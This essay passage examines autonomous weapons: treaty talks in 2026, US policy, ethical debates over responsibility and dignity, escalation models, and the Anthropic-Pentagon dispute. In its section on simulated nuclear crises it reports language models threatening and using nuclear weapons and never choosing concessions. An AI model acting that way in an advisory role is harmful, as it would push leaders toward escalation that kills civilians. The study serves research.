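States could agree on the report partly because they interpreted it differently. Just before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it accepted the text as a "technical reference" that creates no new obligations. Turkey reads "must" in the text as describing duties that each state already has, which for Turkey do not include those of Additional Protocol I. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

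Turkey is right that the text does not describe constant direct control. Its reading of "must" is more damaging, because a state that belongs to few treaties could then accept the whole document and have almost no obligations under it. Austria came to the opposite conclusion. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted the report to be the basis for negotiating a protocol.

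The United States has had its own rules since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, the source of the American demand for appropriate human judgement. The January 2023 version, annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, covers everything from design to use and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Sari (2026), in a legal paper on target selection, points out that it defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

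In some respects the directive is stronger than the Geneva text, because American officials have to follow it and it sets up an approval procedure. But it is national policy, so the US government can rewrite it, and other states have no say in the changes. The 2023 wording may not last, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it. That deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the GGE's official last day.

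### The votes of October and November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states supporting a joint call to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

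In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, went further and approved a resolution that the ICRC described, according to Anews, as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The previous year's resolution had asked only for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Such resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote to negotiate an instrument without wanting it to be binding. Halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

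The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision, whereas the General Assembly votes by majority. Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding instrument, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). On 21 November, after five days of talks, the conference settled on a two-year mandate. Its president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

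The mandate allows the GGE to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate, because the experts now have an instrument to draft, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can do so again when the two years are up.

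The majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and Russia has already said that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums is counterproductive. A separate treaty could contain the ICRC's two rules and a requirement of predictability, but the states whose armies are furthest ahead with these weapons probably would not join. They would be more likely to join a protocol under the CCW, though it too would bind only the states that accept it.

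## The ethical dispute over removing the human decision

States could agree on every rule in a protocol and still disagree about whether it is wrong to let a weapon choose whom to kill. Some critics think it would be wrong even if the weapon broke no law and made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They argue mainly that nobody would be responsible for some deaths, and that no one should die in an attack without another person's judgement. Their opponents reply that chance has always affected who dies in war, whatever the weapon.

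### Responsibility for an unlucky death

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote that it is unethical to use sophisticated autonomous systems in war "unless someone can be held responsible for the decisions they make". The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), quotes this line in his reply to critics who fear responsibility gaps, meaning wrongful deaths for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

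1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for any wrongful death the weapon causes.
2. An autonomous weapon will sometimes kill a civilian in a way that nobody who designed or launched it intended or could have foreseen.
3. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they neither intended nor could have foreseen.
4. It makes no sense to hold the weapon responsible, because it does not understand what it did and nobody can punish it.
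5. So there will be wrongful deaths for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible.
6. So armies may not use autonomous weapons.

Suppose the munition has passed thousands of trials, the commander in the valley knows its weaknesses, and the search covers five freshly checked square kilometres and lasts ten minutes. Then a farmer drives a wet tractor out of a shed into low sun. The reflection happens to match the target profile, and the munition kills him even though nobody was careless.

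Heller compares this case to that of a bombardier who attacks a military base and sees the wind carry some of the bombs into a civilian area. The bombardier has committed no war crime, and neither has a soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot if dozens of civilians arrive while the rocket is in the air. If step 1 rules out the munition, it also rules out the bomber and the rocket, so it is too strong. A more plausible version requires only that someone be responsible for the decision to take the risk. The commander meets that requirement, and the farmer's death is an accident of a kind that has always happened in war.

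That answer works better for one death than for a campaign. In the earlier calculation, a search of this size with a 1% error rate produced 0.1 wrong attacks on average. An army that makes fifty such searches should expect about five wrong attacks, with less than a 1% chance of none. Each death is still bad luck for the commander who launched that munition. But whoever approved all fifty launches could foresee that several people would die this way, so step 2 is false of that approver. Heller similarly argues that operators can hardly claim ignorance if they keep using a weapon that has already behaved unpredictably.

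Real accountability gaps are more likely to come from divided knowledge than from chance. Critics warn that programmers, reviewers, manufacturers and officers will all be able to blame one another. Heller replies that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it didn't know this could happen, but the programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Such a conviction is doubtful, since aiding a crime normally requires that somebody else committed one. Heller's argument also doesn't cover cases where the programmer passed on a warning that never reached the officer. Marta Bo, another contributor to the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, disputes that there will always be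 accountability gaps for mistakes in targeting.

Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any such gap comes from how institutions choose to organise themselves, not from the technology. He points to the US Navy, where a captain who is asleep during a negligent collision still loses her command, because it was her job to build a crew that acts responsibly without her. An army could apply the same principle to divided knowledge by making one officer responsible for telling the people who launch a weapon about its every known weakness. The principle doesn't fit the farmer's death, in which nobody was negligent, and Filler accepts that leaders are not punished for every failure. The army could still investigate, compensate the family and change the weapon's settings, none of which requires someone to blame.

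### Death without another person's judgement

The dignity argument holds that before a person dies in an attack, another person should have judged that particular killing justified, even if the weapon makes no mistakes. It holds that this judgment is owed to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions whom Heller quotes, wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. A person who judges whether to kill can decide not to. Nobody considers the driver when a munition compares the heat of an engine with a target profile.

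Heller answers that weapons do not decide anything. Whoever chose the class of targets decided to kill, and the weapon carries out that decision. He adds that the crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below, and that most American drone killings were "signature strikes" on unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. The victim of a long-range missile cannot tell whether a person or a computer aimed it. Some people might prefer a machine, which would not kill them out of racial hatred or ignore their pleas.

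The comparison with bombing and drone strikes is a problem only for critics who accept those practices. Critics can reply that signature strikes are wrong for the same reason, but then their argument condemns much of the long-range killing of the past century and is no longer specifically about autonomy. They could instead require a person to judge each attack rather than each victim. A commander who thinks seriously about the vehicle crews before launching the munition might then satisfy them.

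The dignity argument seems strongest where a fresh judgement could change the outcome. A soldier facing a crew who have raised their hands can spare them, while a gunner ten miles away cannot. The argument is therefore more persuasive against a weapon that replaces the soldier than against one that replaces the gunner.

Critics also disagree about whether saving lives could outweigh dignity. In a 2018 study that Heller quotes, Daniele Amoroso and his co-authors say that no foreseeable improvement in the technology could override it. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who also object to these weapons on moral grounds, allow that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might. On the stricter view, an army would have to accept 9,000 more deaths to keep human judgement in the killing, which is very hard to defend to the people who would die.

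### Idealised soldiers and idealised machines

Heller's broader charge is that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He cites, among other studies, a 1993 experiment in which trained air-defence officers assessed the threat from aircraft in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. The officers ignored how common each explanation was and how reliable their sources were. They also gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions, and remembered more of it. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

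Heller concludes that real-time control requires people to decide at the moment when they decide worst. He prefers "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target or class of targets beforehand, in calmer conditions, and confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer Heller in the same journal. They say that the critics' argument doesn't depend on soldiers being ideal, because the law of war was written for flawed people and assumes that a person who understands killing will apply the law. They doubt that programming a weapon in advance, when nobody can know exactly what it will do, is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. They also accuse Heller of idealising the machine.

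Schwarz and Renic are most convincing when they criticise Heller's evidence that machines recognise objects as well as people do. Heller cited a Chinese company's accuracy figure of 94.78%, which was for sorting photographs of consumer goods. He also cited a figure of nearly 95% for a weapons detector, which Schwarz and Renic traced to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither product has to cope with smoke, camouflage or an enemy who studies it. Schwarz and Renic's own example, Maven, supports their case less well. An operator using it could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, but a person still approved every target, so the example shows the effect of haste more than of autonomy.

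Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that company claims deserve scepticism and restates his position conditionally. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state seeking to use it must show this. He thinks weapons may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban combat. He also points out that armies can't test soldiers for every situation either, or expose them to a realistic fear of death in training.

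This position is much more defensible than Heller's 2023 claim that it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply better than people, but it may permit less than he expects. Bo objects that human targeting decisions have no clear benchmarks. Heller replies that psychologists have studied such decisions and that armies have extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. But those statistics don't include the soldiers' false-alarm rate, and without it a state would struggle to show that its weapon does at least as well.

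They also disagree about whether only results matter. Heller asks why a machine that doesn't grasp the value of life should make war more violent. Schwarz and Renic predict that it will, but someone who believes that killing without understanding the value of life is wrong in itself can object to such machines without relying on that prediction. Heller says that one either accepts or rejects the premise of such views.

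### If no attack is under control

Heller's bombs in the wind suggest a more sweeping defence of autonomous weapons, the parity argument:

1. A person controls an attack only if they can foresee its effects.
2. Friction and chance prevent anyone from foreseeing the effects of an attack in war.
3. So nobody controls any attack, whether they use an autonomous weapon, artillery or infantry.
4. So a lack of control is no reason to object to autonomous weapons in particular.

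This argument proves too much, because if step 3 were true, a gunner who checks a hillside before shelling it would have no more control than one who fires into a town without looking. It would also mean that no law could require commanders to foresee civilian harm. It would even undermine the case for autonomous weapons, since nobody could predict that they would be more accurate.

The argument that friction rules out control relies on two meanings of "foresee". Friction prevents exact foresight, such as knowing which vehicle will burn and at what minute. But it is often still possible to foresee enough to judge whether the attack is acceptable, which is all that control requires.

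Heller makes a narrower comparison. The ICRC has argued that the user of an autonomous weapon does not apply their intent to each specific attack, because they don't know its exact target, place and time. Heller replies that the same is true of weapons and tactics that militaries have used for decades without ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular.

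| Attack | What a person settles | What chance settles |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle shot at a soldier in view | Target, place and moment | Whether someone steps into the line of fire |
| Barrage on a trench | Area and time | Which soldiers the shells hit, and whether anyone else has just arrived |
| Torpedo dropped on a sonar contact | Stretch of sea and type of target | Which submarine it finds |
| Munition in the valley for two hours | Area, duration and target profile | Which vehicle it hits, where and when, and whether that vehicle is military |

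Schwarz and Renic reply that the weapons that worry them will identify targets from a much broader set of features than an old torpedo does, and that soldiers who fire into an area still understand what it means to kill. The point about features is a good objection to a weapon that searches a city for suspicious people, but a weaker one to the munition in the valley, which searches for one type of vehicle.

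Critics can repair the argument by treating control as a matter of degree. The table then runs roughly from more control to less, and they can object to the last row without objecting to the first. But they must also set a threshold for how much control is enough. If armies may fire a barrage that carries a certain risk to civilians, it is hard to see why they may not launch an autonomous munition that carries the same risk. An argument based on degrees of control can justify banning some uses of autonomous weapons, but not the whole category.

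Another repair is to require foresight of a range of effects. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, notes that a soldier who throws a grenade cannot predict where each fragment will go but still controls the weapon. If wind destroyed control, he says, control would require fair weather. He is right, but a recognition error differs from wind in two ways. A shell that misses usually lands near where the gunner aimed, but a munition that mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher will attack it anywhere in the search area. An enemy also cannot steer the wind, but one who knows the target profile may be able to use a decoy to lead the munition to a school.

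The remaining repair limits what a commander may leave to chance. Chance may decide which of four air-defence vehicles the munition hits, because the commander would accept any of them, but it should not decide whether the munition hits one of them or a bus. Armies already apply this limit to artillery. They let chance determine which soldiers in a trench die, but not whether the shells land on the trench or the village. Because a family may be hiding near any target, the limit can't be absolute, and a commander must also know the range of effects well enough to keep that risk small. These two requirements allow the torpedo over open sea and rule out the two-hour search of a valley with a road through it, without any special rule for autonomy.

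### Wood's case for deciding in advance

Wood argues that armies may use weapons that nobody supervises during the attack if people have limited them properly beforehand. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. They could also add a camera and let the weapon attack only when every sensor identifies the target as a tank. With enough such limits, he says, the weapon extends its user's will. Mistakes remain possible, but in his view people never fully control outcomes, only their actions and the processes they start.

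The example also shows how such plans go wrong. Farmers afraid of daytime air attacks may start ploughing at night, so the war can change the habits the forecast depends on.

Wood rejects the tracking test, under which a weapon must respond to the relevant human reasons. He says that his office thermostat is under his control even if it cools the room when a colleague who needs warmth visits. If the colleague falls ill, Wood is to blame for not thinking of it. But Wood knew about the visit. The refugees in the valley are more like a visitor who arrives unannounced, when nobody can change the setting any more.

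He assumes that the weapon does not learn in the field and that the people who deploy it are competent and act in good faith. He says that assuming bad faith means assuming that no rules will matter. However, many of the failures in earlier sections involved people who acted in good faith but were not fully competent because they were tired, hurried or badly informed.

His case depends mainly on the quality of the decision to deploy. He warns that AI targeting support can lead officers to hand their judgement over to software, whereas he says the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement before launch. But the user may not do so. Suppose targeting software proposes the valley, draws the search area and recommends a target profile, and the commander approves all three in twenty seconds. The munition then carries out a decision that the commander barely considered.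 The same objection applies to Heller's certification, because the moments before a launch are not always calm.

Wood shows that using an unsupervised weapon can be permissible when someone makes an informed decision to launch it. He neither shows nor claims that armies will usually make informed decisions, and he says his argument should not necessarily be read as a case for such weapons.

### Sending a munition or a sergeant

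The commander could also send a sergeant and a platoon into the valley with the same order, to destroy any air-defence vehicles they find in the next two hours. The commander would again not know which vehicles they would attack, where or when. The platoon might also get lost, panic or take revenge for a dead friend, so the munition may well be more predictable. Hardly anyone thinks this unpredictability makes it wrong to send the platoon.

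This is partly because the sergeant can understand the order's purpose. If refugees fill the road or the enemy crews surrender, the sergeant can see that the commander did not mean the order to apply. The munition has only the target profile, which contains only what somebody anticipated.

The sergeant can also refuse. Soldiers often obey orders they should refuse, so this safeguard is unreliable, but an officer who wants to attack the refugees must at least find people willing to do it. With a munition the officer doesn't need their consent, because it will attack whatever fits its settings. Heller warns that if enough soldiers spare enemies they may lawfully kill, their side will lose, and it may be the side defending itself against aggression. This is not an argument against refusing to fire on refugees, who are not lawful targets.

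People can also blame the sergeant. Heller points out that a soldier who kills civilians through an honest mistake commits no war crime, so there is no crime that a commander failed to prevent or punish. In such cases the soldier is no more criminally liable than the munition. They differ when a soldier deliberately shoots a surrendering crew. A munition never kills out of malice, which is an advantage, but the threat of punishment cannot deter it, and it cannot explain its actions to the survivors.

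Filler holds that commanders remain responsible for an attack when they delegate its execution to subordinates or machines. But a sergeant also takes on some responsibility, and can correct an order that turns out to be wrong. A commander who launches a munition without a communications link must anticipate those corrections, and so needs more foresight than one who sends a platoon. How much more depends on what could change during the attack; in the ten-minute search for a lone warship, a sergeant would have had almost nothing to correct.

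## Speed, escalation and political control

A commander who wants human supervision of a munition has to assign someone to the task, keep a communications link open and accept a delay of seconds for each check. An enemy that does without supervision avoids these demands. Governments may therefore loosen control even if they accept every legal and moral argument for keeping it.

### The military case for less supervision

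Jamming is the most immediate pressure. Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* says it gives Ukraine strong incentives to make its drones more autonomous.

Supervisors are also scarce. Suppose one person watches ten munitions and needs two minutes to check each proposed target. That person can check thirty targets an hour, but if all ten munitions propose one in the same minute, the last check starts 18 minutes late, and by then the target may have gone. An army can train more supervisors, though it probably needs the same people as pilots and analysts.

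Lacey (2026) takes the argument from speed furthest in *Humanity's Last Order*. He expects AI to control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and says that any military that keeps people in or on the loop "will lose". His forecast depends on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. He points to the war with Iran, in which American forces planned and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day. By his account, the Maven targeting system had made targeting five times faster, and adding the AI model Claude made it ten times faster again.

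According to the US military, people approved those strikes. The figures therefore show how much an army gains by preparing targets faster, but they are weak evidence of what it would gain by dropping the final approval. If preparation takes five minutes and approval takes twenty seconds, dropping the approval saves about 6% of the time. Seconds matter much more in defence against missiles, where navies have let weapons fire automatically for decades.

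*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* doubts that war at "machine speed" is coming. AI has done well in business, where data is plentiful and situations repeat, but these conditions are rare in war. The article cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated missile shield. Parnas objected that the software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could change when it attacked. He also argued that nobody could test the software realistically beforehand or repair it during a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

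AI has improved enormously since then, and even since the article appeared, when ChatGPT was new. But better software does not remove Parnas's first two objections, because they are about the enemy. They are good reasons not to trust such a system, but they may not stop an army from fielding one if it fears its opponent will do so first.

### When each side relaxes control

A simple game illustrates that fear. Two armies, Blue and Red, each choose whether to supervise their weapons or relax supervision. If only one side relaxes, it gains 3 from being faster and the slower side loses 3. Each side that relaxes also lowers both sides' results by 2, because its weapons might start or widen a war by mistake. The first number in each cell is Blue's result.

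| | Red supervises | Red relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue supervises | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| Blue relaxes | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Blue does better by relaxing whether Red supervises (1 instead of 0) or relaxes (−4 instead of −5). The same is true for Red, so in this prisoner's dilemma both relax and end up with −4, although both would have preferred 0.

The result depends on the numbers. Let g be the gain from being faster, l the loss from being slower and r the harm from the added risk. A side benefits from relaxing supervision only if g > r when its opponent keeps supervision, and only if l > r when its opponent has relaxed it.

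- If g and l are both larger than r, as in the table, both sides relax.
- If g is smaller than r but l is larger, each side does best by copying the other. With g = 1, relaxing first gives −1, so both keep supervising as long as each expects the other to. If either loses that confidence, both end up at −4.
- If g and l are both smaller than r, neither side relaxes, whatever the other does.

The middle case probably fits two armies that only want to defend themselves, since they gain little by striking first but could lose a lot by being slow. They mainly need reassurance, which a treaty might give them. In the prisoner's dilemma, armies need a penalty for cheating. If they expect to face each other for years, the threat to relax human control in return can be that penalty, because a single gain of 1 is small compared with losing 4 in every later round.

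Reassurance and threats both fail if neither side can see what the other is doing. A supervised munition looks the same from outside as an unsupervised one, and a software update can remove the supervisor overnight. Governments may also underestimate r, because they can measure the time they save in every exercise but can only guess at the risk of an accidental war until one happens. The game leaves out civilians, and a government that cares about them has a further reason to supervise.

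### Weapons that react to each other

Suppose Blue and Red drones patrol opposite sides of a border, and a navigation fault sends a Red drone across. Blue's software jams the intruder. Red's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer, and Blue's software fires back at the launcher. The two governments are now in a battle that neither chose. Such fears are older than machine learning. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* quotes an analyst of the Reagan years who warned of "destruction-entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD.

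Whether such an incident grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 1.2 times as violent as the one before, the tenth is about six times as violent as the original incident. At 0.8 times, it is about a tenth as violent. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop the escalation. If Blue responds with 1.5 times the violence it receives and Red with 0.6 times, each full exchange multiplies the violence by 0.9, and the fighting dies out. But Blue can test only its own software and has to guess how Red's will respond.

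This calculation doesn't include speed. Fast weapons don't necessarily escalate more than slow ones, but they give people less time to interrupt. Ten responses at ten seconds each take less than two minutes, and the watch captain on the Gettysburg needed almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. If governments took six hours over each response, the same ten would take two and a half days.

Automated trading can escalate in a similar way. One program's sale lowers a price, which triggers a sale by another program, and the price can collapse before any trader understands why. As on the border, different organisations wrote the programs and nobody tested them together. The comparison is limited because an exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some of the trades, while no outside authority can halt two armies or undo a strike.

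War also has limits on escalation that markets lack. Drones have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition, whereas a trading program can sell shares in a fraction of a second. A border skirmish becomes a war only if governments send more forces or have authorised machines to send them. The comparison with markets makes a runaway exchange of fire plausible, but it can't show how likely one is.

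### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have started to test how language models handle a crisis when they take the place of leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and notified only the player whose choice it had replaced.

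In 95% of the games both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. The use of nuclear weapons was also common:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two, so the 14% represents two cases and the 7% one. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose an extreme option and an accident raised it to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

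GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The deadline was a final turn after which the result stood, and it did not require the models to think faster. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ultimatums than about decisions made in seconds.

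Payne describes two earlier studies, both from 2024, that also found aggressive tendencies in models. Rivera and colleagues found that several models escalated in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model advise a president without close scrutiny, but they are much weaker evidence about how a real crisis would go. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a game to win, particularly when every match has a winner. Real leaders face cabinets, allies and generals who can object or stall. The models were also playing heads of state, which is a very different task from following a target profile, as a drone does. The companies have since released new models, which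 may behave differently.

Payne added accidents to represent the fog of war, but the only accidents in his simulation make an action more aggressive. No order arrives late and no unit gets lost on the way to an attack. The design therefore can't test whether friction sometimes prevents escalation.

### Delay as a safeguard

Clausewitz gives some support to the idea that pauses in war help limit escalation. In the first chapter of *On War* he argues that war in the abstract has no natural limit, because each side must try to outdo the other, which drives both to extremes. He later calls this form absolute war. Real wars fall short of it, partly because they don't consist of a single blow. Armies pause, and commanders who know little about the enemy often wait. A government can use the pause to ask whether its aims still justify the sacrifices.

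If weapons respond to each other within seconds, part of the war loses those pauses and comes closer to the abstract form of war. Political leaders would still decide whether to start the fighting, but they might have no chance to reconsider until much of it was over.

This is an inference from Clausewitz, not a policy he recommended. He thought commanders should try to overcome friction, and he gave other reasons why wars stay limited, including the strength of the defence and political aims. Friction is also an unreliable safeguard. Jamming can delay an order to stop as well as an order to attack. If a commander cancels the attack on the valley after the munition has lost its link, the cancellation will not reach it. And although a slow report can prevent an exchange, a false one can just as easily start one.

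A designed delay can be more selective. Designers could make every new attack wait for a set time but let an order to stop take effect at once. After a first exchange of fire across a border, for example, weapons could keep intercepting incoming missiles but hold all strikes on the other side's territory until a person gave a new order.

The exemption for interception is necessary. A missile travelling at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so a ship that detects it at that distance could be sunk if it waits a minute before intercepting. Waiting to strike the launcher is less dangerous, but it gives the launcher time to move and perhaps fire again. At 40 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within ten kilometres after fifteen minutes, an area of over 300 km².

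An army that adopts such a pause alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If both sides adopt it, neither falls behind, but each has to trust that the other's software will wait. A pause also doesn't make leaders cautious, and some will use it to prepare a larger attack. But it gives them a chance to exercise political control, which is probably worth the disadvantage on a tense border in peacetime, when a mistaken strike could start a war. A pause for every strike is harder to justify once a war has begun.

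### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

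In a January speech announcing a strategy to speed up military AI, defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

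Anthropic presented its refusal on autonomous weapons mainly as a judgement about its product. A source close to the company, quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, said AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, which could cause friendly fire or "unintended escalation". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

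The Pentagon's spokesman said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to letting a supplier decide. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also feared that Claude might stop working at a critical moment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that under secretary Emil Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

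Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the limits on Claude's military version were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms.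 She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's demands.

The second designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. That same day, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two restrictions Judge Lin described. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, at a 40% discount under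 a deal announced on 27 October (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*).

Everyone involved had commercial interests. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion annualized revenue Anthropic reported in February, but the company says the designation has cost it billions in business. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which it did in November. A reputation for caution can attract customers too. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order, while some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Anthropic also made the AI model that selected the sources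 for this account of the dispute.

The Pentagon is right that voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy and cannot remove it, though Anthropic is also right that a manufacturer may know better than its customer how its product fails. But "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's own directive bans autonomous weapons as such. A contract is a weak substitute for a legal ban, because a company that keeps a limit its rivals have dropped may lose the business without preventing the use. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

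## Whether Clausewitz's theory applies to machines

Anthropic's warning about unpredictable AI concerned the models of 2026, and a better model could in principle remove the problem. Many military writers make a stronger claim, that war will stay unpredictable whatever anyone builds. They usually base it on a distinction between war's nature and its character, which they trace to Clausewitz. Hoffman (2017), in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, describes war's nature as whatever sets it apart from other activities: violence, a clash of opposing wills, and a political purpose. Its character is the way people fight, which changes with technology, law and culture. The usual defence of Clausewitz then has four steps:

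1. Friction and chance are part of war's nature.
2. War's nature does not change.
3. New weapons change only war's character.
4. So friction will persist, however good autonomous weapons become.

Hoffman quotes the historian Williamson Murray, who says that no amount of computing power can anticipate all the ways an enemy may adapt. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, colonial powers with far better weapons lost wars of liberation because they could not break their opponents' will.

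Clausewitz is a shaky authority for step 2. He compares war to a chameleon, which in the standard English translation only "slightly adapts its characteristics" to each case. Hoffman prefers a translation in which war "alters its nature somewhat" each time. He also cites the strategist Antulio Echevarria, who holds that new weapons can raise or lower the violence or uncertainty in war, though probably never to zero. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, went further in 2017 and said he was starting to believe that AI would change war's nature.

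### What could count against the defence

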